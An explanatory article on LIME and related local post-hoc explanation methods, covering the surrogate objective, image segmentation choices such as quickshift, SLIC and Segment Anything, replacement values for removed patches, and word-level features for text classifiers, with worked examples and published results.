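# Local post-hoc explanations of image and text classifiers

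## How a simple model can explain one prediction

A local post-hoc explanation describes what led a trained classifier to its output on one input. It usually consists of a few highlighted patches of a photograph or words of a text, each with a number for its influence on the output. Engineers use these explanations to check whether a classifier relies on sensible evidence, since it can do well in tests for reasons that have little to do with its task. The best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). In *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of the method's many variants, Knab, Marton and colleagues counted 21,343 papers that had cited LIME by January 2025.

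### What there is to explain

A classifier takes an input, such as an image or a message, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a photograph that included an acoustic guitar to Google's Inception network, a neural network for recognising objects, and got 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". LIME explains one class at a time. Its explanation for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which makes the mistake easy to understand. Below, $f$ is the classifier and $f(x)$ is the probability it returns for one chosen class on the input $x$.

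A post-hoc explanation is produced after training and does not change the classifier. A short decision tree doesn't need one because a person can read it directly, but a neural network with millions of parameters does. A model-agnostic method uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so the same procedure works on a neural network, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) or a future type of classifier. A local explanation covers the classifier's behaviour on one input and close variants of it. A word can decide the classification of one message and hardly matter across the whole collection, or matter across the collection and have little effect on a particular message.

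### From pixels and embeddings to parts

The numbers a classifier works with are poor units of explanation. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, three per pixel, and nobody can judge whether the green value of a single pixel should have counted towards "Labrador". Many text classifiers turn each word into an embedding, a list of numbers whose individual entries have no meaning a reader could name. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that even a linear model is unreadable when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to its output.

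LIME therefore separates the features that the classifier uses from those that appear in the explanation. The explanation uses interpretable features, which are parts of the input that a person can recognise and that can be kept or removed, such as a word or a patch of an image. If the input $x$ has $d$ such parts, its interpretable representation is a binary vector $z$ of length $d$, with 1 for each part that is present and 0 for each part that is removed. The classifier receives the perturbed input $x_z$, a copy of $x$ without the parts marked 0, rather than $z$ itself.

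In this notation, $z_j = 1$ means that part $j$ is kept, $z_j = 0$ means that it is removed, and the original input is the vector of all ones. Ribeiro and colleagues also use 1 for "kept", but they write $z'$ for the vector and reserve $z$ for the perturbed input. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) instead uses 1 for a masked patch, and *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) uses 1 for a masked pixel. Anyone comparing formulas across papers has to check which convention each paper uses, because swapping the ones and zeros reverses the sign of every coefficient in a linear model.

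### The objective

The idea behind LIME is that a function too complicated to describe as a whole may still be simple around a single point, much as a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight. So the method looks for a simple model, the surrogate, whose outputs match the classifier's on perturbed copies of one input. Ribeiro and colleagues write the search as

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

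Here $x$ is the input to explain and $\xi(x)$ is its explanation. $G$ is a family of models simple enough to show to a person, and $g$ is one member of it. It takes the binary vector $z$ and returns a number, an estimate of $f(x_z)$. In the usual case $G$ contains only linear models,

$$g(z) = w_0 + w_1 z_1 + \dots + w_d z_d,$$

and the coefficient $w_j$ is the number that the user sees next to part $j$. (The 2016 paper leaves out the constant $w_0$, which the standard software includes.)

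The term $L(f, g, \pi_x)$ measures how badly the surrogate misses the classifier's outputs. For linear surrogates it is a weighted sum of squared errors over the sampled vectors:

$$L(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(x_z) - g(z)\bigr)^2$$

The weight $\pi_x(z)$ makes the explanation local. It shrinks as the perturbed input moves away from $x$, so an error on a copy with one word missing counts more than an error on a copy with most words missing. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance between the original and the copy and $\sigma$, the bandwidth, controls how fast the weight falls.

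The last term, $\Omega(g)$, penalizes complexity. For a decision tree, it could be the depth. For linear surrogates, the 2016 paper sets the penalty to zero if at most $K$ coefficients are nonzero and to infinity otherwise, which rules out any longer explanation. The argmin then selects the $g$ with the smallest total. A larger $K$ allows a closer fit but gives the reader more to take in. Ribeiro and colleagues used $K = 10$ for the guitar photograph and $K = 6$ when they showed explanations to lay people.

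### Five steps

LIME approximates this objective by sampling. The defaults below for images come from *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021), a mathematical analysis of the method.

1. Divide the input into $d$ interpretable features. For a text these are its distinct words. For an image they are superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour that a segmentation algorithm finds. One of Garreau and Mardaoui's example images has 72.
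2. Perturb the input. Draw many binary vectors at random and build $x_z$ for each of them. A word marked 0 simply disappears from the text. An image cannot have a hole in it, so a patch marked 0 receives a replacement value, by default its own average colour. With 72 patches there are $2^{72}$ possible vectors, about $4.7 \times 10^{21}$, of which the software draws 1,000.
3. Query the classifier on every perturbed input and record $f(x_z)$. Nothing else in the procedure touches the classifier, which is why its internal workings do not matter. It is also where most of the time goes. In 2016 one explanation of an Inception prediction took about ten minutes, while a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds for 5,000 samples on a laptop.
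4. Weight each perturbed input by its closeness to the original, so that copies with more parts missing count for less.
5. Fit the surrogate to the recorded outputs and read off its coefficients. The 2016 version first selects $K$ features with the Lasso, a form of regression that pushes many coefficients to exactly zero, and then estimates their weights by least squares. The present default is ridge regression, which only shrinks the coefficients a little. The user typically sees the five patches with the largest positive coefficients.

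### The newsgroup classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues tried the method on a classifier that sorted messages from internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was a support vector machine with single words as features, and it was right on 94% of held-out messages from the same collection. The explanation of one prediction gave high importance to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion.

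The classifier relied on "Posting" because the word occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the class "Atheism". The word therefore predicted the class very well within the collection but was useless outside it. Removing the headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of people who posted often.

To test how this reliance affected accuracy on other text, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each of the two subjects. The classifier was right on 57.3% of them, compared with 50% for guessing. They also trained a second version after removing many of the suspect words by hand. It did worse on the newsgroup messages (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone who chose between the two by held-out accuracy would have picked the wrong one. Lay people recruited online mostly picked the right one when they saw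 explanations from both classifiers side by side. This result supports explanations in general more than LIME in particular, since a cruder procedure, which removes the most influential words one by one, also helped them, though less.

The example is convincing because the word counts and the web pages are evidence against "Posting" that does not depend on the surrogate. The explanation helped only by showing where to look. Often no such check is available, and then a great deal depends on how the explanation was produced.

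### Three choices behind every explanation

*bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) breaks surrogate methods into separate modules and treats LIME as one of many possible combinations. Someone has to choose the interpretable features, the neighbourhood (the perturbed inputs and their weights) and the kind of surrogate. Each choice can change the explanation even when the classifier stays the same, and an example small enough to work out by hand can show this.

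In this example, only two words can be removed from a message, "Posting" and "Church". The probabilities of "Atheism" in the table are invented. The weight halves with every word removed, and the last column shows the output of the linear surrogate with the smallest weighted squared error.

| "Posting" | "Church" | Classifier $f(x_z)$ | Weight | Surrogate $g(z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.78 |
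| 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The surrogate is $g(z) = 0.40 + 0.54 z_1 - 0.16 z_2$. A user would conclude that "Posting" counts strongly for "Atheism" and "Church" weakly against it. If the two words are treated as a single feature, only the top and bottom rows remain, the coefficient is $0.80 - 0.48 = 0.32$, and the explanation no longer shows that the words have opposite effects. If the features stay separate but all four rows get the same weight, the coefficients become 0.51 and −0.19. A decision tree with four leaves, used in place of the linear model, reproduces the classifier's column exactly. It also shows that removing "Church" raises the probability by 0.10 when "Posting" is present and by 0.28 when it is absent, a difference that the single coefficient −0.16 hides.

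On real classifiers the differences can be much larger. Earlier research had found that neural networks trained to sort scanned documents into types such as invoices and forms lean on identification codes printed on the pages, a shortcut much like "Posting". In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) explained a network trained on the same document collection. They divided 60 pages into boxes around pieces of text and, separately, into superpixels from SLIC, a common segmentation algorithm. With the boxes, the code ranked as the most important part of 15 pages. With SLIC, it was among the top five parts on only 5 of those 15, and its average rank on the other 10 was about 39. An analyst with only the superpixels would have missed the shortcut on most of these 15 pages. Because the comparison starts from pages where the boxes had already put the code first,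 it cannot show how often SLIC alone would have found it.

A simple model cannot explain a prediction that depends on something its features cannot represent. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so a list of present and absent patches cannot represent it.

The choice of neighbourhood includes the choice of what replaces a removed part. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, took a photograph that a classifier labelled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83% and covered every patch except one. When they filled the covered patches with their average colours, the probability was 77%. When they filled them with black, it was 9%. Both pictures correspond to the same binary vector, so the fill determines which probability the surrogate has to fit. Neither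 picture looks much like an ordinary photograph. LIME's results also vary with how the software draws the vectors, sets the bandwidth and measures distance (*Regional Explanations*, 2026).

A linear surrogate adds up separate contributions, but the classifier may not behave that way. In *LIMEtree* (2020), Sokol and Flach return to the dog example, where the two most important patches have coefficients of about 0.4 and 0.3. Keeping only the first patch gave the 77% above. Under the linear model, restoring the second should add about 30 percentage points, which would take the probability past 100%, but it added only 4. Sokol and Flach instead use a regression tree, which can give each combination of patches its own value, though the reader then has to follow the explanation branch by branch.

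## Dividing an image into patches that can be switched off

Sokol and Flach divided the dog photograph into 11 patches, and an explanation of the photograph can assign numbers only to those patches. If an ear and some snow share a patch, they get a single coefficient, and no later step can separate them. The division also fixes the length of the binary vector and, together with the replacement value, determines every altered image that the classifier receives.

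### From a binary vector to an image

A division assigns each pixel to exactly one of $d$ patches. Alongside the original image $x$, the software prepares a replacement image $r$ of the same size, which holds the value that each pixel takes when its patch is off. For a pixel $u$ in patch $j$, the perturbed input then has the value

$$(x_z)_u = z_j\,x_u + (1 - z_j)\,r_u.$$

If $z_j = 1$, the second term is zero and the pixel keeps its original value. If $z_j = 0$, it takes the replacement value. In a colour image the formula applies to each of the three colour values separately. The vector of all zeros gives $r$.

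For example, a strip of eight grey pixels might have brightness values 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, on a scale from 0 (black) to 10 (white). Patch 1 is the three dark pixels, patch 2 is the five bright ones, and switching off a patch turns its pixels black. Then $z = (1, 0)$ produces 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and $z = (0, 1)$ produces 0, 0, 0, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8. Two patches allow four possible images, including the original and a completely black strip.

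### Quickshift and SLIC

Ribeiro and colleagues leave the choice of segmentation algorithm open. The standard software uses quickshift by default, and SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering) is the usual alternative. Both treat a pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for its colour and two for its position, so two pixels are close if they lie near each other in the image and have similar colours.

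Quickshift is a mode-seeking algorithm, which means that it looks for the places where points crowd together. It has three steps.

1. Compute a density for every pixel. The usual formula adds up $\exp(-D^2/2h^2)$ over the pixels around it, where $D$ is the distance in the five coordinates and $h$ is the kernel size. The sum is large for a pixel with many close neighbours.
2. Link every pixel to the nearest pixel that has a higher density. Anyone who follows the links from pixel to pixel climbs towards a peak.
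3. Cut all links longer than a chosen maximum. The pixels that remain connected form a patch.

On the strip, each pixel has only two coordinates, its position and its brightness. With $h = 1$ the first two steps give these values:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Density | 1.74 | 2.21 | 1.74 | 1.75 | 2.36 | 2.48 | 2.36 | 1.75 |
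| Linked to pixel | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 6 | none | 6 | 7 |
| Length of link | 1 | 6.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |

Only the link from pixel 2 across the change in brightness is long. With a maximum length of 3, quickshift removes that link and leaves two patches, the dark pixels and the bright ones. With a maximum of 7, the whole strip would be a single patch. The user doesn't specify the number of patches, which depends on the image, the kernel size and the maximum length.

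SLIC starts from a number of patches. It is a version of k-means, a standard method for sorting points into $k$ groups.

1. Place the chosen number of centres at regular intervals across the image, each with the colour found at that place.
2. Assign every pixel to the closest centre, again by colour and position together.
3. Move each centre to the average position and average colour of its pixels.
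4. Repeat the second and third steps until the centres stop moving.

With pixels 3 and 7 as the first centres, SLIC finds the same two patches in the strip in a single round. Pixel 4 is next to pixel 3, but the jump in brightness puts it at a distance of 6.1 from pixel 3 and only 3 from pixel 7, so it joins pixel 7's patch. A compactness parameter, set by the user, controls how much differences in colour count relative to differences in position. If brightness differences count only a sixth as much, pixel 4 joins the dark patch and the boundary moves to the middle of the strip, between two equally bright pixels. High compactness makes patches more regular, but their boundaries follow the edges in the image less closely.

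Neither algorithm has any information about objects. Both work well when an object differs in colour from its surroundings, but less well on noisy images and partly covered objects. *LIMEcraft* (2021), a modified LIME, therefore lets the user outline a skin lesion or a car by hand before a clustering algorithm subdivides the image. The best algorithm for dividing an image automatically also varies with the subject. In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019), compact watershed, which makes very small patches of even size, gave the best explanations on malaria images, and quickshift was the least suitable. Such small patches would probably do worse where the features that matter are large and uneven.

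### Grids and object-shaped segments

A regular grid divides every image into the same rectangles, regardless of its content. It requires only a number of rows and columns, and its patches are equal in size, which makes their coefficients easier to compare. However, the grid lines cut through objects.

Segmentation foundation models are large neural networks that have learned from huge image collections to outline whole objects. In *Beyond Pixels*, Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) use one of them, Segment Anything (SAM), to make the patches for LIME. They prompt SAM with a grid of 32 by 32 points and collect the regions it outlines. Many of these overlap, since SAM may outline a car and also its doors and windscreen. Knab and colleagues discard regions of fewer than 500 pixels and arrange the rest in a tree, with the car above its parts. The binary vector has one entry for each region at the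 top level, and leftover pixels join the nearest region. A user who wants more detail can split the most important regions into their parts and run LIME again. In one example, the classifier labelled a picture of a cross between a horse and a zebra as "zebra" with a probability of 0.17. The first run highlighted the whole animal, and the second highlighted parts with a zebra-like pattern.

Their comparison covers 100 images and four conventional algorithms, which they tuned to produce about as many patches as SAM (21 per image on average). The explanations highlighted at most three patches. Removing these changed the label of 72 images with SAM, 39 with SLIC and 33 with quickshift. Keeping only these patches preserved the label of 77, 74 and 68 images respectively, so by this measure SAM and SLIC were nearly equal. SAM's advantage also depends on the classifier. The figures above are for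 EfficientNetB4. With ConvNeXt, removing the highlighted patches changed the label of 67 images with SAM, 64 with SLIC and 62 with quickshift.

The difference in popularity was larger. Knab and colleagues asked 87 people to rate explanations of 20 images from 1 to 5 for how well they explained the predicted concept. SAM's patches averaged 4.16, SLIC's 3.01 and quickshift's 1.99. A neat outline of an airliner will score well even if the classifier relied on the runway. Knab and colleagues warn that an explanation people find intuitive may not match how the model works.

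Object-shaped segments can also fail completely. Given a photograph of a hermit crab that is hard to see against the sand, SAM returned the whole image as one region. The binary vector then has only one entry, so LIME cannot compare the effects of different regions. SLIC divided the same photograph into multiple regions.

### What to put where a patch was

Simple replacements need no further model. The common ones differ in how much of the patch they leave behind:

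| Replacement | Value of $r_u$ | What stays visible |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | the average over the patch | its general colour, and the edges between patches |
| Black | 0 | the outline of the patch against its neighbours |
| Grey | a fixed grey, or the average colour of the training images | the same outline, often with less contrast |
| Blur | a weighted average of the pixels around $u$ | coarse shapes and colours |

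By default, LIME replaces a switched-off patch with its mean colour, and Sokol and Flach describe when this fails to remove anything. A patch of nearly uniform colour, as often found in blurred backgrounds, looks the same after the replacement. Small patches tend to be uniform too, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. In the eight-pixel strip, the dark patch is uniformly 2 and the bright one uniformly 8, so replacing them with their means changes nothing. All four binary vectors therefore give the same strip, and both coefficients are zero for every possible classifier. In Sokol and Flach's dog photograph, the snow turned into off-white patches that still look like snow. If such a patch gets a coefficient near zero, the classifier may still depend heavily on snow.

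Filling each patch with its mean colour also leaks information about the original image. Quickshift and SLIC draw boundaries where the colour changes, so the filled patches preserve many of the edges between objects, and a classifier can often still recognise the resulting mosaic.

Filling removed patches with a single fixed colour hides their content and the edges between neighbouring removed patches, but not the edges between removed and kept patches. The colour also only represents missing content if the classifier does not associate it with any class. This assumption can fail badly, since a black area can be a night sky or a dark animal. In Sokol and Flach's example, changing the fill from mean colour to black removed most of the dog's predicted probability.

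Softening the edges is a partial remedy. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, use the average colour of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and fade it in towards the middle of each patch. In the formula, the single number $z_j$ gives way to a value $m_u$ for each pixel:

$$(x_z)_u = m_u\,x_u + (1 - m_u)\,r_u$$

The value $m_u$ comes from a mask that is 0 on removed patches and 1 on all others, blurred with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation is 10 pixels. It is close to 0 in the middle of a removed patch and rises towards 1 near the patch's border and beyond. The blur removes most of the hard outlines, but the soft grey areas it leaves are still unusual in a photograph.

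### What patches cannot express

The 2016 paper's sepia example is easy to turn into a calculation. Take an invented "retro" classifier that returns the share of the image with a sepia tone, so that a fully sepia photograph gets a probability of 1. The average of brown pixels is brown. With mean-colour replacement, every perturbed input is therefore as sepia as the original, the classifier returns 1 each time, and the surrogate has a constant of 1 and coefficients of zero. With black replacement, each removed patch takes away its share of the area, and

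$$f(x_z) = a_1 z_1 + a_2 z_2 + \dots + a_d z_d,$$

where $a_j$ is the area of patch $j$ as a fraction of the whole. A linear surrogate fits this perfectly. Its coefficients are the sizes of the patches, and the user sees the largest ones highlighted, perhaps the sky and a wall. The fit gives no warning, because the surrogate reproduces the classifier's answers exactly and the word "sepia" still appears nowhere in the explanation.

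A texture that covers the whole picture causes the opposite problem if the classifier can recognise it from a small sample. Suppose that a classifier for woven cloth returns 1 if any of 10 patches still shows the weave, and 0 if all 10 are off. If the software switches each patch on or off by a coin toss and gives all perturbed inputs equal weight, a patch's coefficient is the average output with the patch on minus the average output with it off. This is $1 - (1 - 1/2^9)$, or about 0.002, so every coefficient is close to zero even though the classifier uses only the weave.

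Patch boundaries can also split a shape that the classifier detects only as a whole. Garreau and Mardaoui analyse a detector that returns 1 if every pixel of a given shape is bright and 0 otherwise. With black replacement and equal weights, their formula gives each of the $p$ patches that contain part of the shape a coefficient of $1/2^{p-1}$. The coefficient is 1 if the shape lies within one patch, 0.5 per patch if it spans two, and 0.125 per patch if it spans four. An object that lies within one patch can therefore rank above an equally decisive one that the algorithm has split across four.

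When an object shares a patch with its background, the coefficient covers both, and users have to guess which mattered. They will tend to guess the object. In a photograph of a boat, a high coefficient for a patch containing the lower hull and some water will look like evidence that the classifier recognises boats, although the water alone could produce the same coefficient.

### Document images as a test case

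Scanned pages are hard to divide by grouping pixels of similar colour, because they are mostly black marks on white and their meaning lies in text and layout. Telnoff and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories. They explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and which the network often confuses. They took text boxes from text-recognition software, replaced all removed parts with black, and used a linear surrogate.

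To measure consistency, they ran LIME repeatedly on the same page with fresh random vectors and compared the resulting patch rankings. A score of 1 means that every run ranked the patches in the same order. They measured local fidelity by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the surrogate reproduces.

| Division of the page | Consistency | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 |
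| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 |
| Text boxes, rest of the page as one patch | 0.875 | 0.571 |
| Text boxes and 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 |

The table only partly supports Telnoff and colleagues' conclusion that divisions which follow the structure of a document produce more stable and more faithful explanations. The most consistent division is the plain 4 by 4 grid, which ignores document structure but has only 16 patches. When the text boxes are combined with finer grids, consistency falls steadily, and from 10 by 10 onwards it is below SLIC's. Their plots for individual pages also show consistency falling as the number of patches rises.

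The decline occurs because the average coefficient shrinks as the number of patches grows, while its random error stays about the same. If coin tosses decide which patches are switched off and all perturbed inputs have equal weight, the random error of a coefficient is about $2s/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of perturbed inputs and $s$ is the typical size of the surrogate's errors. For $N = 1{,}000$ and $s = 0.1$, that is 0.006. If the patches together account for 0.8 of the probability, the average coefficient is 0.05 with 16 patches and 0.004 with 200. An error of 0.006 rarely changes the ranking of 16 patches, but with 200 it is larger than most of the coefficients, so the ranking changes from run to run even if the patches follow the text perfectly.

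A regression with more coefficients usually fits its own data better. On pure noise, 200 coefficients and 1,000 perturbed inputs give an $R^2$ of about 0.2. If Telnoff and colleagues measured the fit on the same inputs they used to estimate the surrogate, this would favour divisions with many patches, which may be part of why quickshift beats SLIC. Text boxes have a higher $R^2$ than both, and this advantage is harder to explain by the number of patches. Even so, a linear surrogate with text boxes leaves over 40% of the variation unexplained.

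A more serious difficulty is that the text-box version never covers the background. Margins, ruled lines and blank paper stay in place in every perturbed input, and each removed piece of text becomes a black rectangle of the same size and position, so the layout of an invoice remains visible even when all its text is gone. With SLIC and quickshift, large parts of the white page turn black. The surrogates therefore describe the network's behaviour on two very different sets of images, and the higher $R^2$ may mean that this behaviour is easier to model on the text-box images.

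Telnoff and colleagues isolated this effect by running the text boxes again with the rest of the page as one additional patch, which hardly changes the number of patches. Consistency dropped a little and $R^2$ stayed about the same, but the insertion score fell from 0.764 to 0.179. The insertion test starts from a masked page, restores the highest-ranked patches first and averages the probability along the way. The masked page still had its background in the first run but was entirely black in the second, so much of the high score for text boxes could come from the visible background. SLIC scored 0.374, between the two.

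LIME revealed the identification-code shortcut on 15 pages when the patches were text boxes, but mostly missed it with SLIC patches, ranking the code as low as 71st. Telnoff and colleagues cite earlier work in which strong models lost much of their accuracy when the codes were obscured, which is evidence for the shortcut that doesn't depend on LIME.

Telnoff and colleagues attribute such low ranks to SLIC's coarse patches, which absorb a small code into the surrounding paper and dilute its importance. This can only be part of the explanation, because switching off a patch that contains the whole code still removes the code, so the patch's coefficient should stay high. Splitting the code between two patches is more damaging, since the network may recognise it from the half that remains. Ranking at least 71 patches per page also leaves plenty of room for random error. And SLIC's black patches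 disturb the background, which can outweigh the effect of a few printed characters. The simplest check is to cover only the code on each of the 15 pages and read off the new probability, which requires no surrogate.

Whichever cause dominates, the text boxes made the code visible because somebody had a reason to treat pieces of text as units. An analyst who doesn't suspect a shortcut has no such reason to choose the right division in advance.

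### Segmentation against the choice of method

LIME is one of several methods that switch patches off and record the classifier's outputs. Papers usually compare these methods as a whole, but Pihlgren and Främling separated them into components. They combined different segmentations, sampling schemes and formulas into more than 300 procedures and ran each on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with three neural networks, which took close to a billion queries. To score a procedure, they blanked out each image in ten steps, once starting with the least important pixels and once with the most important, and subtracted the second run's average probability from the first's. Higher scores are better.

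The comparison of segmentations is better controlled than the one on documents, because both segmentations used the same fill and smoothing and had about the same number of patches (49 cells in a 7 by 7 grid, and 49 starting centres for SLIC). The columns below show four formulas for turning recorded outputs into a score per patch. LIME fits a linear model, SHAP does the same but weights the perturbed inputs differently, RISE averages the output with the patch present, and PDA (prediction difference analysis) averages the drop in output with the patch removed.

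| | PDA | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 14.9 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| SLIC | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |

Switching from the grid to SLIC adds 2.2 to 2.9 points, while changing the formula within a row changes the result by at most 1.2. Pihlgren and Främling also tried scoring each pixel separately by mixing the scores of nearby patches according to the smoothed masks. This raised LIME's result on the grid from 15.0 to 16.8, again more than any change of formula.

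Here, "method" for LIME means only the least-squares fit of a linear model, without the weights that make an explanation local. All four formulas process the same recorded outputs, so it is not surprising that they mostly agree. The agreement breaks down when there are few queries. With 50 randomly perturbed inputs, LIME scored 6.8 and RISE 16.0. A linear model of 49 patches has 50 numbers to estimate, so 50 inputs are too few to average out errors. With 400 inputs LIME reached 24.1, ahead of RISE at 22.9, and with several thousand it reached 25.8. The number of queries thus affected LIME's score much more than the segmentation did.

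Pihlgren and Främling point out that nobody knows how well such a score predicts whether an explanation helps people. Computing the score also involves replacing pixels with a flat colour, much as the explanation methods do when they perturb an image. An explanation that described little more than the network's response to flat colour could therefore still score well.

SLIC beat a grid of equal size on photographs, but a much coarser grid beat SLIC on documents. These results are compatible because colour edges often follow objects in a photograph but rarely follow anything useful on a page. Quickshift, the default in LIME, came last on the malaria images, in the ratings and the removal test for EfficientNetB4 in *Beyond Pixels*, and in consistency on the documents.

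## Dividing a text into words that can be left out

A text already consists of separate words, so LIME needs no segmentation algorithm for it. Someone still has to decide whether a word that occurs three times is one feature or three, and what replaces it when LIME removes it. The replacement makes no difference to a classifier that only counts words, but when a classifier processes words in order, the two decisions can determine whether a word seems to matter.

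### One feature per word or per position

By default, LIME has one binary feature for each distinct word. If "good" occurs ten times and its entry in $z$ is 0, LIME removes all ten occurrences, as Mardaoui and Garreau explain in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2021). Users can turn off the software's `bow` ("bag of words") setting to get one feature for each position in the text. The same word can then have a large coefficient where it first appears and a small one later.

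The review "good plot, good music, but the acting is not good" has ten words but only eight distinct ones, so LIME's binary vector has eight entries by default and ten with position features. If LIME removes only "good" under the default, all three occurrences disappear and the classifier receives "plot, music, but the acting is not".

Suppose that a text contains "good" three times, and that a classifier returns 0.9 if "good" occurs anywhere in the text and 0.1 otherwise. If the features are distinct words, the coefficient of "good" is 0.8, the word's full effect. If the features are positions, removing one "good" has no effect while another remains. When each position is removed independently with probability 1/2 and all perturbed copies have equal weight, the other two are both missing in a quarter of the copies, so each "good" gets a coefficient of 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.2, and the three coefficients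 add up to only 0.6.

Position features work better when the occurrences of a word have different effects. Suppose that in another classifier the first two occurrences of "good" each add 0.2 to the output, while the last one, which follows "not", subtracts 0.4. If "not" stays in the text, removing all three occurrences leaves the output unchanged, and a reader would conclude that "good" hardly matters. Separate features for the three positions would show two positive effects and a negative one.

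Neither choice can represent word order directly. "The plot is good but not the acting" and "the acting is good but not the plot" contain the same words but make opposite judgements. No binary vector for one sentence can produce the other, because removing words does not reorder the rest. The classifier's sensitivity to order can show up only indirectly, for example when the same word has different coefficients at different positions.

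LIME's documentation advises users to choose word positions as features only if the classifier uses word order in some way. Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, use word order. ferret, an open-source library that can apply LIME to transformers, uses position features. They are also the default in DIANNA, another such library (*Source code for lime_text*).

A setting in LIME determines where a text is split into words. By default, LIME splits at every character that is not a letter, a digit or an underscore. It therefore splits "wasn't" at the apostrophe into two features, "wasn" and "t", and the effect of the negation may be divided between them.

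### Tokens, phrases and sentences

Before a transformer processes a text, a tokenizer divides it into tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary and may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. If the tokenizer splits "unwatchable" into "un", "watch" and "able", an explanation method that uses tokens as features can remove "un" alone and turn a complaint into praise. This may reveal something about the classifier, but a coefficient for "un" is harder to interpret than one for the whole word.

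Larger units have the opposite drawback. The table shows what each choice can express about the review.

| Unit | Features | Repetition of "good" | Negation in "not good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct word | 8 | one coefficient for all three | "not" has its own coefficient, but "good" shares one with the praise |
| Position | 10 | three coefficients | one coefficient for each word |
| Token | 10 or more | three coefficients | one coefficient for each word |
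| Phrase | 4 | mixed with the neighbouring words | one coefficient for "is not good" |
| Sentence | 1 | not visible | not visible |

The four phrases are "good plot", "good music", "but the acting" and "is not good". Their coefficients could show that a classifier responds to the criticism of the acting, but not whether it would respond the same way to "good" without "not". If the whole sentence is the only unit, there are no parts to compare, as when SAM returned the hermit crab as a single region.

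### What the classifier receives instead of the word

For images, the replacement value is a colour or a blur. For texts, there are four common options, shown here for the removal of "not" from "the acting is not good":

| Removal | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete the word and close the gap | the acting is good |
| Insert a placeholder word | the acting is UNKWORDZ good |
| Insert the model's mask token, shown as ▢ | the acting is ▢ good |
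| Blank the word but keep its place | the acting is (empty) good |

LIME deletes words when its features are distinct words, and replaces them with the placeholder UNKWORDZ when its features are word positions. DIANNA expects a tokenizer with a mask token. These options affect different types of classifier differently.

A bag-of-words model receives only a list of word counts, usually rescaled. For such a model all four options normally produce the same input, because the placeholder and the mask are not in its dictionary. But removing a word can still change the numbers for the words that remain. In the common TF-IDF scheme, which Mardaoui and Garreau analyse, word $j$ has the value

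$$\phi_j = \frac{m_j v_j}{\sqrt{m_1^2 v_1^2 + \dots + m_D^2 v_D^2}},$$

where $m_j$ is the number of times the word occurs in the text, $v_j$ is larger the fewer documents in the collection contain it, and $D$ is the size of the dictionary. The denominator keeps the length of the whole vector at 1. If the eight words of the review are equally common in the collection, the $v_j$ cancel and the denominator is $\sqrt{9 + 7} = 4$. "Good" then has the value 0.75 and every other word 0.25. Without "good" the denominator is $\sqrt{7}$, and the value of "plot" rises from 0.25 to 0.38, although "plot" itself is unchanged.

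Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the explanations remain sensible for a linear classifier of this kind. A word's coefficient is approximately its weight in the classifier multiplied by its TF-IDF value in the text. But if the dictionary also contains pairs of neighbouring words, deleting "not" from "is not good" creates the pair "is good", which the original review did not contain. Replacing "not" with a placeholder prevents this.

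A recurrent network processes a text one word at a time. It keeps a list of numbers, the state $h$, and updates it with the embedding $e_t$ of each new word:

$$h_t = R(h_{t-1}, e_t).$$

Deleting a word skips one update, so the network applies the update for "good" to the state it had after "is". With a placeholder, the network updates its state using the embedding for unknown words, which may be close to arbitrary if the training texts contained few unknown words. Blanking usually means replacing the word's embedding with zeros. This keeps the number of updates the same, but $R(h, 0)$ generally differs from $h$, so even a blank changes the state.

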